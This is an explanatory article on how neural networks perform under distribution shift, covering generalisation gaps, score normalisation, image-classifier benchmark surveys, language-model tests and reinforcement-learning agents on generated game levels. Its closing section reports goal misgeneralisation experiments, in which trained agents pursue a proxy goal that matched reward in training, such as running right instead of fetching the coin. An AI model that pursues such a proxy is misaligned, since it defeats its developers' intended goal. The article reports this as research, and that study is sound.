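# Upward generalisation in deep learning: why networks often withstand distribution shift but rarely do better than in training

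## What it means to do better out of distribution than in training

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers. Once in use, a trained network often receives data unlike its training data. For example, a medical classifier may be used at a new hospital, or a game-playing program may be run on a level that was not in its training. The network's performance may then fall, hold steady or rise. *Upward generalisation* means doing better in unseen conditions than in training, though it is not a settled technical term. How often it happens depends a good deal on what counts as doing better.

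### Training, testing and shift

Training uses a number called the *loss*, which measures how badly the network is doing. For a network that labels photographs, the loss is high when it gives the correct label a low probability. The standard training method, gradient descent, computes whether a small increase in each of the network's adjustable numbers would raise or lower the loss, then changes them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times on successive batches of examples.

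Reinforcement learning does not use correct labels. The network, usually called an *agent*, acts in a game or simulator and receives *rewards*, which are scores for single actions or outcomes. Training adjusts the agent to raise its *return*, the total reward over one episode, such as one play of a level.

The *training distribution* is the range of inputs or tasks a network trains on, together with their frequencies. If a network trains on ten thousand cats and three lynxes, lynxes are in its training distribution but are rare. Because a network can memorise the examples it trains on, researchers test it on held-out examples. If these come from the same source as the training examples, the test is *in distribution*. If they come from a different source, the test is *out of distribution*, and the difference between the sources is a *distribution shift*.

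Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sorts shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the rule linking input to answer does not, as when a new camera photographs the same species in different light. Under *label shift*, the frequencies of the answers change, as when an epidemic raises the share of patients who have a disease without changing how the disease looks. Under *concept shift*, the rule changes, so last year's correct answer is now wrong. Zhao warns against using these names without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is. In reinforcement learning, a new level can also change how the world responds to an action or what earns a reward.

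### Robustness and upward generalisation

The usual yardstick is the *generalisation gap*: performance in training, or on held-out data like the training data, minus performance under the test conditions. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it for agents as

gap = average return on training tasks − average return on test tasks

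and reverse the order for losses, where lower is better. Other researchers use the phrase more narrowly. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) splits the difference between a model's results on an old test set and a new one into three parts. One comes from adapting models to the old test set, another from the changed source of the data, and the last from chance in sampling the new set. Only the last carries the name "generalisation gap" there. The part that bears on robustness is the second, the "distribution gap".

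A *robust* network keeps most of its in-distribution performance under a shift, so its gap stays small. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) gives the example of a small network trained on rotated images of handwritten digits and tested at angles from −25 to 125 degrees, in steps of five. Accuracy was nearly identical at every angle from −5 to 85, including some outside the training range.

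To generalise upward, the network would have to read digits at unfamiliar angles better than at the angles it was trained on, which would make the gap negative. Zhao writes error under the new conditions as error under the old conditions plus a term for the effect of changing distributions. This term is small for a robust network and would be negative for one that generalises upward. The equation allows a negative term, but it is true by definition, so it doesn't by itself explain either case. Mathematical bounds on the term all need some assumption about how the old and new conditions relate.

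Most researchers expect networks to perform worse out of distribution than in training. In *Generalization in neural networks*, Rohlfs (2022) arranges generalisation in six steps, from new samples of the same population up to entirely new kinds of data and abstract concepts, and expects performance to fall with distance from the training data. Rohlfs also notes that the field has no universally accepted terms for these steps.

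### Why a higher score can mean little

An easier test is enough to produce a negative gap. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) shows this with a method simple enough to analyse exactly. The experiment used 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines, kept the training distribution fixed, and changed only the weight each image carried in the test. Without any improvement in the learner, some weightings gave a lower error than a test that matched the training distribution, while others gave a higher one. The images that counted heavily in the lower-error tests counted for little in the higher-error ones.

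A shortcut that happens to work more often in new conditions can also raise a network's score without any new competence. Zhao describes a toy problem in which one feature of the input always determines the right answer, while a second agrees with that answer only some of the time. If the second feature agrees in 90% of training cases and the network relies on it alone, the network scores 90% in training. Its score rises to 98% in conditions where the agreement is 98%, and falls to 10% where the agreement is 10%. Both changes come from relying on the second feature, but anyone who tested only the first of these conditions would report an improvement.

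Raw points bring a further problem, because two versions of a task seldom share a scale. The standard remedy is a *normalised score*, which expresses a result as a share of what is achievable on that task. Procgen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates, shows how the calculation works. The usual protocol trains an agent on 200 levels of a game and tests it on the full range of levels. For each game, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of an agent trained with its view of the game masked, which is what one can earn blind. The ceiling is the best achievable score. In many of the games it is obvious. In two where it is not, the benchmark's makers used the score of an agent trained for eight billion steps, whose play looked close to optimal. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization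 in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the report of a Procgen competition, then applies the formula

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is the agent's average return, R_min the floor and R_max the ceiling.

Normalising scores can reverse the conclusion about whether an agent did better out of distribution. In the Procgen game StarPilot, the floor and ceiling are 1.5 and 35 on the hard setting, and 2.5 and 64 on the easy one. If an agent trains on the hard setting and averages 30 there, then averages 40 on the easy setting, its raw score rises by a third but its normalised score falls from 85% to 61%.

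Normalising scores puts them on the same scale but does not make the levels equally difficult. Suppose an agent earns 80 of a possible 100 in training and 90 of a possible 100 on a set of unseen levels. The scores are already on the same scale, and the gap is −10. But the new levels are easier, and a second agent that trained on them from the start earns 97. The first agent did ten points better than it did in training, but seven points worse than it would have done if it had trained on the new levels. Anyone who claims that upward generalisation is rare, or common, has to specify which comparison they mean.

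In the example of the easier game levels, the rise in the agent's score completely conceals the harm done by the shift. A drop in score can also exaggerate the harm. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, discusses software that finds the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out. If a detector trained in Europe does badly in North America, part of the drop may occur because the North American photographs are harder for any detector, including one trained there.

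### Four comparisons

The *own-score comparison* sets a network's test score against its own training score. It requires training only one network and shows whether the system does better or worse under the new conditions, but it reveals little about why. Koh and colleagues accept it as a measure of the shift where the training and test conditions are roughly interchangeable, which researchers can't assume in most studies of shift. Koh and colleagues could assume it for their photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, because dividing the cameras at random left neither group obviously harder than the other.

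The *matched-training comparison* compares a model's test score with that of a second model trained on the test conditions. Both models are scored on the same test, so its difficulty doesn't bias the comparison. Koh and colleagues call this "test-to-test" when the second model is trained only on the test conditions. They used it for none of their ten datasets, because a fair comparison needs as much training data from the test conditions as from the original ones, and they didn't have enough. Where they could, they instead trained the second model on a mixture of data from both. Because that model has to fit both sets of conditions, it may score lower than one trained only on the test conditions, so outperforming it is weaker evidence of upward generalisation.

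The measured performance gap depends heavily on the baseline. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for data recorded over time, gives an example in which a model scores 10% out of distribution. The gap is 65 points when the baseline is a model trained on mixed data, which scores 75%. Another common baseline gives a gap of 75 points, but no model could recover ten of those points.

Training on a different distribution can work better than training on the target distribution itself. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* argues that a well-chosen training distribution can make a target task easier to learn than it would be from the target distribution, and in some game experiments agents trained in other environments outperform those trained in the test environment. When both sides have equal data and computation, such a result is about the best possible evidence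 that the original training taught something that training on the target did not.

The natural yardstick for a network that learns by imitation is the *teacher comparison*, which sets the network's score against that of the people, models or recorded behaviour it learned from. The network's training score measures how closely it agrees with the teacher rather than how well it performs. A network that copies the moves of club chess players may go on to beat them, but only in the kinds of position on which it trained. Beating the teacher is therefore not necessarily evidence of how the network performs in unfamiliar conditions.

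Finally, the *difficulty comparison* tests whether a network succeeds on problems longer or harder than any in training. Kirk and colleagues describe one version, *productivity*, as the ability to extend predictions past the lengths seen in training, and illustrate it with an agent that stacks blocks. Suppose such an agent has practised on towers of at most five blocks, and builds five-block towers in 95% of attempts and ten-block towers in 60%. Its success rate has fallen by 35 percentage points, but it has built taller towers than any training task required. The difficulty comparison can detect this extension of ability, which an own-score comparison would record as a failure. It isn't always clear what counts as harder, though. A problem with twice as many steps may require a new skill or only more repetitions of an old one, and researchers have to establish which.

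### Where a distribution ends

All of this assumes that we can tell unfamiliar conditions from familiar ones. We can with rotated digits, because the experimenter chose the angles, but even then the shift is a matter of degree, since a digit tilted one degree past the training range is barely unfamiliar. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives two ways to measure the size of a shift. The first is the increase in a model's error between the two sets of data. This measure doesn't work here because it defines a large shift as a large loss of performance, so no large shift could improve performance. The second is a statistical distance between the two distributions, with a threshold above which the shift counts as significant. This measure allows for shifts that improve performance, but it requires choosing a distance and a threshold, and reasonable people can disagree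 about both.

Language models make it harder to establish that a test is out of distribution, because they learn from a large part of the public internet and their developers often do not disclose the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, notes that older tests could introduce a category of object that the training set lacked. When a model has trained on loosely labelled data from the open world, nobody can verify that a category is absent. Zhao infers that a model may look robust only because the benchmark resembles something in its training data. An apparent case of upward generalisation may have the same explanation.

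One solution is to study a model small enough to know everything about. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. It then put typing errors into a chosen percentage of the words, one error per word, so that the percentage set the size of the shift. The models worked letter by letter, so a misspelling could not also change how the text was divided into units. Misspellings are routine for commercial models, though, even if they are foreign to models of this kind. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 observes that large language models now answer misspelt or entirely novel phrasings without trouble, and proposes treating generalisation as a continuous spectrum of how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen.

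Another fix is to specify which distribution is meant. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, note that modern models are trained in stages, each with its own data. They are pretrained on a huge body of text, then trained on worked examples of instructions and responses, then trained further on data such as people's preferences. An input can therefore be familiar from one stage and unfamiliar from another. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format, which may be ordinary in the pretraining data but strange compared with the instruction examples. If the model fails on this request, the problem is its ability to follow instructions rather than its knowledge.

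Improvement can be measured for a single later stage of training, but not for training as a whole. Pretraining scores a model on predicting text, and that score cannot be converted into a mark on a mathematics exam, so the two cannot be compared. For a round of reinforcement learning, developers know which problems they used, and they can test the model before and after the round on problems they left out. The result applies only to that round. It cannot show that a problem was new to the model, because the pretraining data may have included something similar.

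### Two claims in one

The claim that networks "withstand shift but rarely do better" combines two statements, that trained networks are usually robust, losing little performance when conditions change, and that they seldom improve. Either could be false even if the other is true.

The *WILDS* benchmark shows that networks can be fragile under distribution shift, but it can't be used to estimate how often they are, so it doesn't refute the claim that they often withstand it. Performance dropped substantially on every dataset in the benchmark, but Koh and colleagues chose the datasets for that reason and left out others that had real shifts but no appreciable drop.

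The claim that networks rarely do better than in training has different weaknesses. It could be true only because there is little room to improve, since a network that is right 99% of the time in training can gain at most one percentage point. It could also look true because few people search for counterexamples. Researchers test for drops in performance because these can break products and endanger patients, but they have little reason to investigate a model that does unexpectedly well in a new hospital. The claim also depends on which of the four comparisons is used. Networks might often improve on their own scores, because many tests are easy, but rarely outperform matched training.

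## Benchmark surveys: how scores change when the data change

Much of the evidence on how networks handle unfamiliar data comes from image classification, where researchers can collect hundreds of trained models and test them all on a new set of pictures. Most of these surveys use the own-score comparison and take a model's accuracy on held-out pictures like the training ones as its home score. Scores usually fall on the new pictures, often by predictable amounts.

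### Rebuilding two famous test sets

CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, were the standard tests of image classifiers in the 2010s. By 2019 researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost ten years, so the models might have become good at those images and little else. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets following the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the collection that had supplied the old ones. For the new ImageNet set, known as ImageNetV2, they drew 10,000 from the photo site Flickr, all uploaded in a similar period to the originals. They followed the original labelling instructions and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

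Every model lost about 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows the best model on each test and a much weaker one.

| Model | Old test | New test | Points lost | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 times |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 times |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 times |
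| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 times |

The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted each set of results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are greater than 1, meaning that later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. This counts against the suspicion that years of tuning had merely fitted models to the old images, since later models would then have gained less on the new ones. Chance can't explain the drop either, because it moves a score on 10,000 images by only about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images differed from the old ones in some way that affected the models' scores, despite the care taken to match them.

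The best models lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy on the new images, but their error rates grew by the largest factor, so whether they were also the most robust depends on the measure. None of them did as well on the new images as on the old ones. If the fitted lines are extended, new accuracy equals old accuracy only at an old accuracy of 105% for CIFAR-10 and 184% for ImageNet. A model with a perfect score on the old images would get about 96% on the new CIFAR-10 images and 91% on the new ImageNet ones. The ImageNet figure is a long extrapolation, because the best model tested had an accuracy of only 83%.

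### Accuracy on the line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these, 78 had ordinary ImageNet training with nothing added to make them robust. All 78 scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test, and their scores on the two tests, plotted against each other, lay almost exactly on a straight line.

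In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how far this pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy under the shift against its in-distribution accuracy. Both axes used a *probit* scale, which stretches the ranges near 0% and 100%, so that moving from 98% to 99% covers more distance than moving from 50% to 51%. R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set. It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years than their training images.

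Older methods fell on the same lines as modern networks when accuracy on shifted data was plotted against accuracy on the original test data. These included nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar ones in the training data. Training for longer, or on more data of the same kind, only moved a model along its line. Models on these lines scored lower on the shifted data than on the original.

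Accuracy on the new images can be predicted from accuracy on the old ones, but it is still lower. On the ImageNet fit above, a model that scores 70% on the old images should score 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% should score 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old images therefore goes with a gain of about eleven points on the new ones. But the better model would still score 11.4 points lower on the new images than on the old ones, and lower than the weaker model scores on the old images.

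### Effective robustness and what CLIP changed

Because better models tend to do better everywhere, a high score under a shift isn't by itself a sign of robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the shifted test but lost nearly three times as many points. To separate the two things, they define *effective robustness* as a model's height above the line:

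effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy the line predicts from the standard test

Suppose a model scores 80% on the old ImageNet images and 71% on the new ones. The line predicts 68.6%, so its effective robustness is 2.4 points. It has lost nine points, and it would need an effective robustness of 11.4 points to match its old score. Few models have come near that. The high-accuracy outliers that Taori and colleagues single out were all trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set, one group of them on a billion Instagram pictures, and they scored between 1.1 and 2.1 points above the line. Extra data didn't always help, since one network trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below the line.

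A model can also rise above the line even as its accuracy falls. Some networks in the survey were trained to resist *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly to fool a classifier. On a test of neighbouring video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. Yet the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard network, scored on average 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the ordinary version.

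OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with text from the web, and it can sort images into classes from verbal descriptions without training on a labelled dataset for the task. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, and both scored slightly above the usual line. ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10 formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the two test sets but still below it. Miller and colleagues infer that the usual drop occurs partly because training on the original data biases a model towards that data, and partly because the rebuilt images are harder for current methods. When they trained ImageNet networks further on CIFAR-10, the results returned to the usual line. In these tests, broad pretraining reduced the drop but did not reverse it.

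The comparison also means something different for a model like CLIP. Neither test set is its training distribution, so the gap between its two scores measures how the tests differ for a model trained on neither dataset specifically. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that web data may already include the styles used in tests of shift, so the test may have been partly familiar to CLIP, as to other models trained on such data.

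### Where the line bends or breaks

The survey by Miller and colleagues has its own exceptions. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples, networks look for tumours in slides from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new one, so the first accuracy was nearly useless for predicting the second. Accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 pictures was also a poor predictor of accuracy on pictures with added random noise (R² of 0.44). R² rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across the pixels in the same pattern as the pictures themselves.

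Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can even do worse under shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world gave a misleading clue to the answer. In one version, they also corrupted labels with a probability of one half. Among models that had memorised all the corrupted labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse under the shift. The relationship was positive with clean labels, despite the misleading clue, and positive but weaker when models trained on the corrupted labels without fully memorising them. The reversal in these images therefore required corrupted labels, full memorisation and a misleading clue.

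Another criticism concerns which shifts researchers choose to test. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier that sees cows mostly on pasture and camels mostly on sand, and comes to treat any animal on grass as a cow. New photographs reveal this flaw only if they break the link between animal and background. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most leading benchmarks don't break such links. The paper derives conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on an unstable clue, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets it audits still show accuracy on the line. If the paper is right, the trend partly reflects which tests researchers have built.

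Pooling test images can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 1,800 models on 71,433 chest X-rays from a source left out of training. Across all these images, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on data from the training sources. The researchers then used a search to select 55,000 of the images, over three quarters of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that did better on the training sources tended to do worse. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this reversal, since the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The effect was much smaller elsewhere. In a benchmark that moves from photographs and paintings to sketches, the comparable subset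 held only 6% of the images.

These subsets come from a search for the lowest correlation, so they show that such groups of images exist, but not how often a hospital would encounter that mix. A negative correlation is also not a case of upward generalisation, because it only compares models with one another, and all of them may have lost accuracy.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, find that home accuracy is a weak guide to how well a network transfers to new classes. They train networks on one set of classes, freeze everything except the last layer, and train a new last layer on entirely different classes. This tests whether what a network has learned is useful for a new task, which Miller and colleagues did not test. Networks with nearly identical home accuracy could differ markedly on the new classes.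 The team also compared older and newer versions of 20 published network designs, where the newer version had higher ImageNet accuracy. They report that across nine new datasets, choosing the newer version picked the better performer only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. Choosing by measures of how the network arranges images internally picked it 73% of the time.

### Language models on altered tests

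Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar survey of language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They took seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, tuned each on 128 examples from one dataset, and tested it on that dataset and seven others. They did this twice, tuning once on SNLI and once on MNLI. This gave 98 comparisons between a model's score on the dataset it was tuned on and its score on another dataset, and the score on the other dataset was lower in all of them.

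The size of the drop varied widely. The largest OPT model, tuned on SNLI, scored 96.1% on SNLI itself, 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. Some of the drop came from the choice of datasets and the way results were reported. Two of the out-of-distribution datasets, HANS and ANLI, were designed to expose models' weaknesses, and Boglioni and colleagues report each model at the point in training when its in-distribution score was highest.

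Their figures also allow a matched-training comparison, which most surveys lack, because they tuned the same models on equal numbers of examples from SNLI and MNLI. In 13 of 14 comparisons, the model tuned on the test's own dataset beat the one tuned on the other dataset, by 3 to 24 points. In the exception, an OLMo2 model tuned on SNLI scored 61.4% on MNLI, against 61.2% for the same model tuned on MNLI, a difference well within the spread between runs. Choosing each model by its best score on its own dataset favours the model tuned on the test's dataset, but hardly by enough to explain margins of 20 points. Tuning on the other dataset gave no real advantage on this small task.

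Rewriting a familiar test can reveal more than moving to another dataset. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of openly documented language models saved at points during pretraining. In one test, they took eight well-known datasets for classifying texts by sentiment or topic and flipped the labels in the examples shown to the model, so that "a great movie" counted as negative. In another, they generated 200 variants of each of several classic trick puzzles. A third test used simple sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer was 8, where a model that copied the pattern would output 4.

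Performance on these tests swung sharply. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model got 81% on the broken number pattern after reading 2.17 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of text. At 2.19 trillion it got 0%, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. Scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable throughout pretraining. The team compared the probabilities that the model gave to the right and wrong answers, so badly formatted answers can't explain the swings. A single further training step barely changed the model's behaviour. Averaging five saved copies of the model reduced the swings but did not remove them.

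Two copies of one model, saved at different points in training, can perform similarly on standard tests and very differently when a test breaks a familiar pattern. The difference can carry over to other tasks. Wen and colleagues picked one copy that did well on their tests, saved after 4.5 trillion tokens of training, and one that did badly, saved after 4.9 trillion, and gave both the same extra training in mathematics. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the earlier copy then scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. The earlier copy also beat the one from the end of pretraining, although further training had improved in-distribution performance. The results of a survey that tests one saved copy of each model may therefore depend partly on when the developers stopped training, though none of this shows a model doing better in unfamiliar conditions than in training.

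### Does any natural shift raise scores?

Recht and colleagues made three versions of their new ImageNet test set from the same pool of Flickr photographs, varying only how readily human workers had agreed that a picture showed the class in question. On the version closest to the original test in level of agreement, models scored 11.8 points lower on average than on the old images. On the version made from the pictures with the most agreement, the same models scored 2.1 points higher than on the old images, because the pictures were easier.

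Harder pictures might explain the drops in accuracy if easier ones explain the rise. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports this with a "confusion score", which uses a model's own predictions to estimate how confusing each picture is. Shifted test sets contain more pictures with high confusion scores, and the paper identifies this as a major source of the lost accuracy.

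The new images do not seem to be harder for people. Agreement among human workers was slightly higher on the version of ImageNetV2 on which models lost 11.8 points than on the original test, 73% against 71%. People also classify the old and new images about equally well, according to the human studies that Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues cite. The new images may be hard only for networks trained on the old data, because that training fails to generalise to them. In that case, calling the images "harder" redescribes the drop without explaining it. Recht and colleagues added part of the new test set to the training data, and this could not account for the size of the drop. Their result gives some support to the idea that the images are hard for these networks whatever they train on, though the new images were a tiny fraction of the training data.

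Like *WILDS*, the surveys included tests built to expose weaknesses, which are a poor guide to how often networks improve. The surveys therefore had fewer chances to find a rise than their length suggests. Of the seven natural shifts Taori and colleagues used, two scored a model on its worst answer across a run of neighbouring video frames, which can't be better than its answer on the central frame. Another, ImageNet-A, contained only pictures that a standard network had already got wrong. The satellite survey by Miller and colleagues compared average accuracy on familiar data with accuracy in the worst region on later data, and a worst region would fall below the average even if nothing had shifted.

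### Why the surveys leave the cause open

A survey of finished models shows whose scores fall less, but those models usually differ in several respects at once. The networks with extra training data in Taori and colleagues' collection also differ in design, in the source of their pictures and in how they were trained. When one stands two points above the line and another slightly below it, we can't tell from the survey which difference was responsible. Some of the studies described here isolate causes better because the researchers changed one thing at a time. Miller and colleagues varied the amount of training data, and Sanyal and colleagues corrupted the labels.

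A new set of photographs may differ from the old one in lighting, framing, the poses of the objects and the judgement of whoever selected them. Recht and colleagues could not identify which differences made their images harder. They also could not compare networks trained on the old images with networks trained on a similar number of new ones, because ImageNet's training set has over a million images and they had collected only 10,000, for testing.

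## Controlled experiments with agents in games and simulators

In a game or simulator, researchers can change one feature and keep everything else fixed, which was rarely possible in the surveys of image classifiers. They also set the reward and can apply the same rules in training and testing, so they can easily compare an agent's test score with its own training score. Agents in these experiments usually score lower in unfamiliar conditions than in training. The notable gains appear in comparisons between agents, where those trained under easier or more varied conditions sometimes beat those trained under the test conditions.

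### Learning from generated levels

Many of these experiments use *procedural generation*, the method behind Procgen's levels. A program builds each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same level, and there are billions of seeds, so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others it has never seen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game built for this purpose. A character starts at the left of the level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching the obstacles. Only the coin earns reward, so an agent's score is the percentage of levels it solves.

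The team trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, from which they encountered about two million different levels. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. The table gives averages over five training runs for a small network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
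|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The deeper network's 33-point gap between training and new levels shrank to less than two points with 4,000 training levels and almost disappeared with 16,000. The same generator produced the training and test levels, so the gap measures how far an agent had memorised particular levels. A new kind of level would be a further challenge.

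The same pattern holds across the 16 games of Procgen. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. One experiment imitated older Atari tests by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but tests with randomly chosen sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

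### When the test score is higher

Cobbe and colleagues give 36 pairs of training and test scores for CoinRun and two other games. The test score is higher in five pairs, all from agents that had at least 128,000 training levels. The largest margin is about half a point, in a maze game where the training scores varied by more than that from run to run. With an unlimited supply of levels, training and test levels come from the same source and hardly ever repeat, so the true gap should be zero and small differences in either direction are due to chance.

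Noise added in training could create a larger but equally spurious gain. Cobbe and colleagues tried several ways to stop agents memorising a set of 500 levels, including penalties on large network weights and coloured patches that hid parts of the picture. Replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one, with some small probability at each step, worked better than either. This improved scores on new levels, but the random actions also make an agent play worse while they are in use. If researchers recorded the training score with random actions on and the test score with them off, the agent would appear to improve without having become any better at the game.

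The tables also contain a more interesting result from a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, in which each coin earns one point and collecting every coin in a level earns nine more. After two billion training steps, agents trained on 1,600 levels averaged 10.4 points on those same levels, while agents trained on an unlimited supply averaged 15.9 on levels they had never seen. A random set of 1,600 levels should be about as hard as any other, so this amounts to a matched-training comparison, in which the agents trained on more levels scored 5.5 points higher.

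Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in scores to an accidental curriculum. A large set of levels includes some that are easy for a beginner, and training on more levels makes an agent more likely to learn skills that transfer between them. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reports similar rises in many Procgen games. It also describes training an agent on a single difficult level in each of eight games. Random play almost never reached the reward, so the agent had nothing to learn from and still averaged zero after 200 million steps. An agent trained on other levels would do better if it solved that level even occasionally.

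Training on more levels does not always lead to a higher score. In ordinary CoinRun, the deeper network solved 99.4% of levels when trained and tested on the same 100, but 98.3% of new levels when trained on an unlimited number. The advantage of unlimited levels in CoinRun-Platforms also partly reflects how long the agents trained. They had not finished learning after two billion steps, and agents with unlimited levels needed about six billion to reach a stable score of around 20 points.

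### Losing skill and losing the goal

An agent can score lower on an easier task. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player earns reward the first time it crosses each line segment of a grid, and the game ends if an enemy catches it. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) filled in one segment before a trained agent began to play, which can't happen in the normal game. The agent had slightly less to do, but its reward fell to roughly a tenth of what it had been. The team also trained benchmark agents on each altered version of the game, to tell whether a starting position was hard in itself or the original agent was badly prepared for it.

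An agent can also lose reward while still playing well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to dodge the obstacles and reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agent still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level, but usually ignored the coin.

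During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward. Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. They also made the end wall passable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through.

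Three other experiments produced similar behaviour:

- An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent rewarded for opening chests trained where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although it needed only half of them.

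To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other is that it is following a fixed rule from what it sees to what it does. They diagnose goal misgeneralisation when reward is low and the first explanation fits better. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the wrong square were goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that moved at random until it reached a memorised route.

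Reward alone would therefore give a misleading account of the CoinRun agent, which scored poorly after the shift but could still get through levels. The same mismatch between reward and ability can also raise an agent's score. If the experimenters had placed the coin early on the only path through the level, an agent that simply runs right would have reached it before most of the obstacles, and so scored higher than in training without any new skill.

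Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made agents miss it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. The 100,000 levels already varied in almost every other respect, so total variety mattered less than whether the coin was ever somewhere other than the end of the level during training.

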